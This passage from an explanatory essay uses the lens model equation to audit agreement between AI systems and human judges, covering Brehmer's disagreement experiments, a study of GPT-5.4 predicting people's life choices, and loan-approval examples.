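An R of 0.70 is realistic for a person. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a study in which 16 managers of insurance agencies judged 200 job candidates, each described by 66 cues. When the researchers tested the models on other candidates, the managers' R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. With a C of zero, agreement between the least and most consistent managers could not exceed 0.32, even if their policies were identical. Averaging all the managers' judgments gave an R of 0.74, higher than for any individual, so an auditor who wants to compare an AI with a group's shared policy should use the average rating.

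Doherty and colleagues interpret a low R as inconsistency, but it can also come from unrecorded information or from a rule that a weighted sum does not describe. Gemini, acting as a recruiter, nearly always gave the same profile the same score, yet its R was about 0.95.

Analysts often leave out the second term of the equation, either because they assume C is zero or because the term is usually small, but it can matter in an audit. Suppose the first AI and its officer both read employer references that are missing from the auditor's spreadsheet, and C is 0.5 as a result. Their agreement rises from 0.67 to 0.78. An auditor who assumed C was zero would then calculate a G of 1.17, which is impossible for a correlation. For the second AI, whose R values are both 0.97, the second term can add at most 0.06 to the agreement.

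G is also weaker evidence about the weights than it seems. *Determinants of linear judgment* calls it the "matching" index, but it measures how well the predictions match, and very different weights can produce similar predictions when the cues are correlated. The equation also ignores differences in the average rating, because all its terms are correlations, so an AI that rated every applicant two points lower than the officer would have perfect agreement.

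### Brehmer's experiments on disagreement

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used this equation to study why people keep disagreeing even when they are trying to agree. In the standard experiment, as Dhami and Olsson describe it, two people first learned different policies for the same kind of problem. They then worked on new problems together, unaware that their policies differed. For each problem, they made separate judgments, discussed any disagreement until they reached a joint answer, and then privately reconsidered their own judgments.

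The participants' policies became more similar over time, but their judgments did not agree much more than before, because the values of R fell as G rose. If G rises from 0.50 to 0.90 while both values of R fall from 0.95 to 0.70, and C is zero, agreement goes from 0.45 to 0.44. Brehmer's explanation was that people abandon an old policy faster than they learn to apply a new one. In a 1976 review quoted by Doherty and colleagues, he blamed inconsistency for people's failure to reach lasting agreement.

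People also agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though their policies remained further apart. They agreed less when the outcome was hard to predict from the cues, mainly because they were less consistent. If a bank's loan officers work alongside an AI, they might adopt much of the AI's policy while the agreement rate stays the same, or the agreement rate might rise because the applicants changed.

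People are poor at diagnosing these disagreements themselves. Doherty and colleagues describe a re-enactment of the negotiations over a three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971. Three of the original negotiators from each side rated 25 possible contracts that differed in length, pay and two other issues. They were confident they understood their counterparts' policies, but the fitted weights showed they did not. Brehmer thought that people who can't see a pattern in their opponents' judgments tend to suspect bad motives.

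### Predicting a person from an LLM or from another person

Abdel Haq and colleagues asked whether another person or an LLM is the better guide to someone's choices. They showed Americans pairs of life stories, several paragraphs long, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The lives differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and other ways. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, either directly or after reasoning.

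| | Another person | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Agreement with a person's choice | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Correlation with own repeated choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.4 predicts a person's choice better than another person does. Abdel Haq and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't mean that LLMs know our preferences better than we do. GPT-5.4 is more consistent, and it tends to choose what most people would choose, while another person may belong to the minority.

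Their model separates these effects. It resembles the lens model equation with a C of zero, except that the square root of the correlation between repeated choices replaces R. This square root is 0.70 for people and 0.91 for GPT-5.4's direct choices. Dividing out the inconsistency gives an underlying correlation of 0.44 between two people and 0.51 between a person and GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 had been as inconsistent as a person, its correlation with a person's choice would have been 0.25. About 70% of its advantage over another person therefore comes from consistency, as with A's advantage over a second loan officer.

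The rest comes from following the majority. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, without noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in each pair. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly predicts the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answers directly and 92% when it reasons, though these estimates have standard errors of about 12 points. Giving the LLM a person's demographic details and answers to questions about their attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results. GPT-5.4 predicts the typical respondent's preferences well, but it doesn't seem to predict much of how individuals differ from the typical respondent.

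### Good agreement and poor trade-offs

The same study shows that an LLM can predict choices well and still make the wrong trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues used trade-off ratios to value longevity and the avoidance of hardship at work in terms of income. They then compared these values with the ones they estimated from people's choices:

| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Value of longevity, compared with people's | Value of avoiding hardship, compared with people's |
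|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |
| o3 | 0.36 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | +44% | -32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | -31% | -31% |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | -5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | -72% | +34% |

Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions but made its trade-offs less like people's. GPT-4o was one of the worst predictors but had the most human-like trade-offs. Many of these percentages have large standard errors, up to 48 points, so the exact ranking is unreliable. But the difference in the value of longevity for GPT-5.4 with reasoning is statistically significant.

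Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may improve a model's predictions by helping it identify the most important features of a story, but may not help it weigh features that every story has, such as income and longevity. Many choices probably don't depend on the exact trade-off between these features. If one life has a happier family, more money and a later death, almost any sensible weights lead to the same choice.

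At a loan desk where few applicants are in arrears, the same problem would make AI B seem more like the officers than it is. B treats applicants without arrears exactly as the officers do. If 4% of applicants are in arrears and half of all applicants have high incomes, B's overall approval rate is less than one percentage point above the officers'. B would agree with an officer's decision 51.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for a second officer with the same policy, a difference that hardly any audit could detect.

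If a recession then put 40% of applicants in arrears, B's approval rate would be seven percentage points higher than the officers' would have been, although neither policy had changed. To detect the difference beforehand, the auditor would have to add many more applicants in arrears to the common set, including some with high incomes, and have both the officers and B decide their cases.
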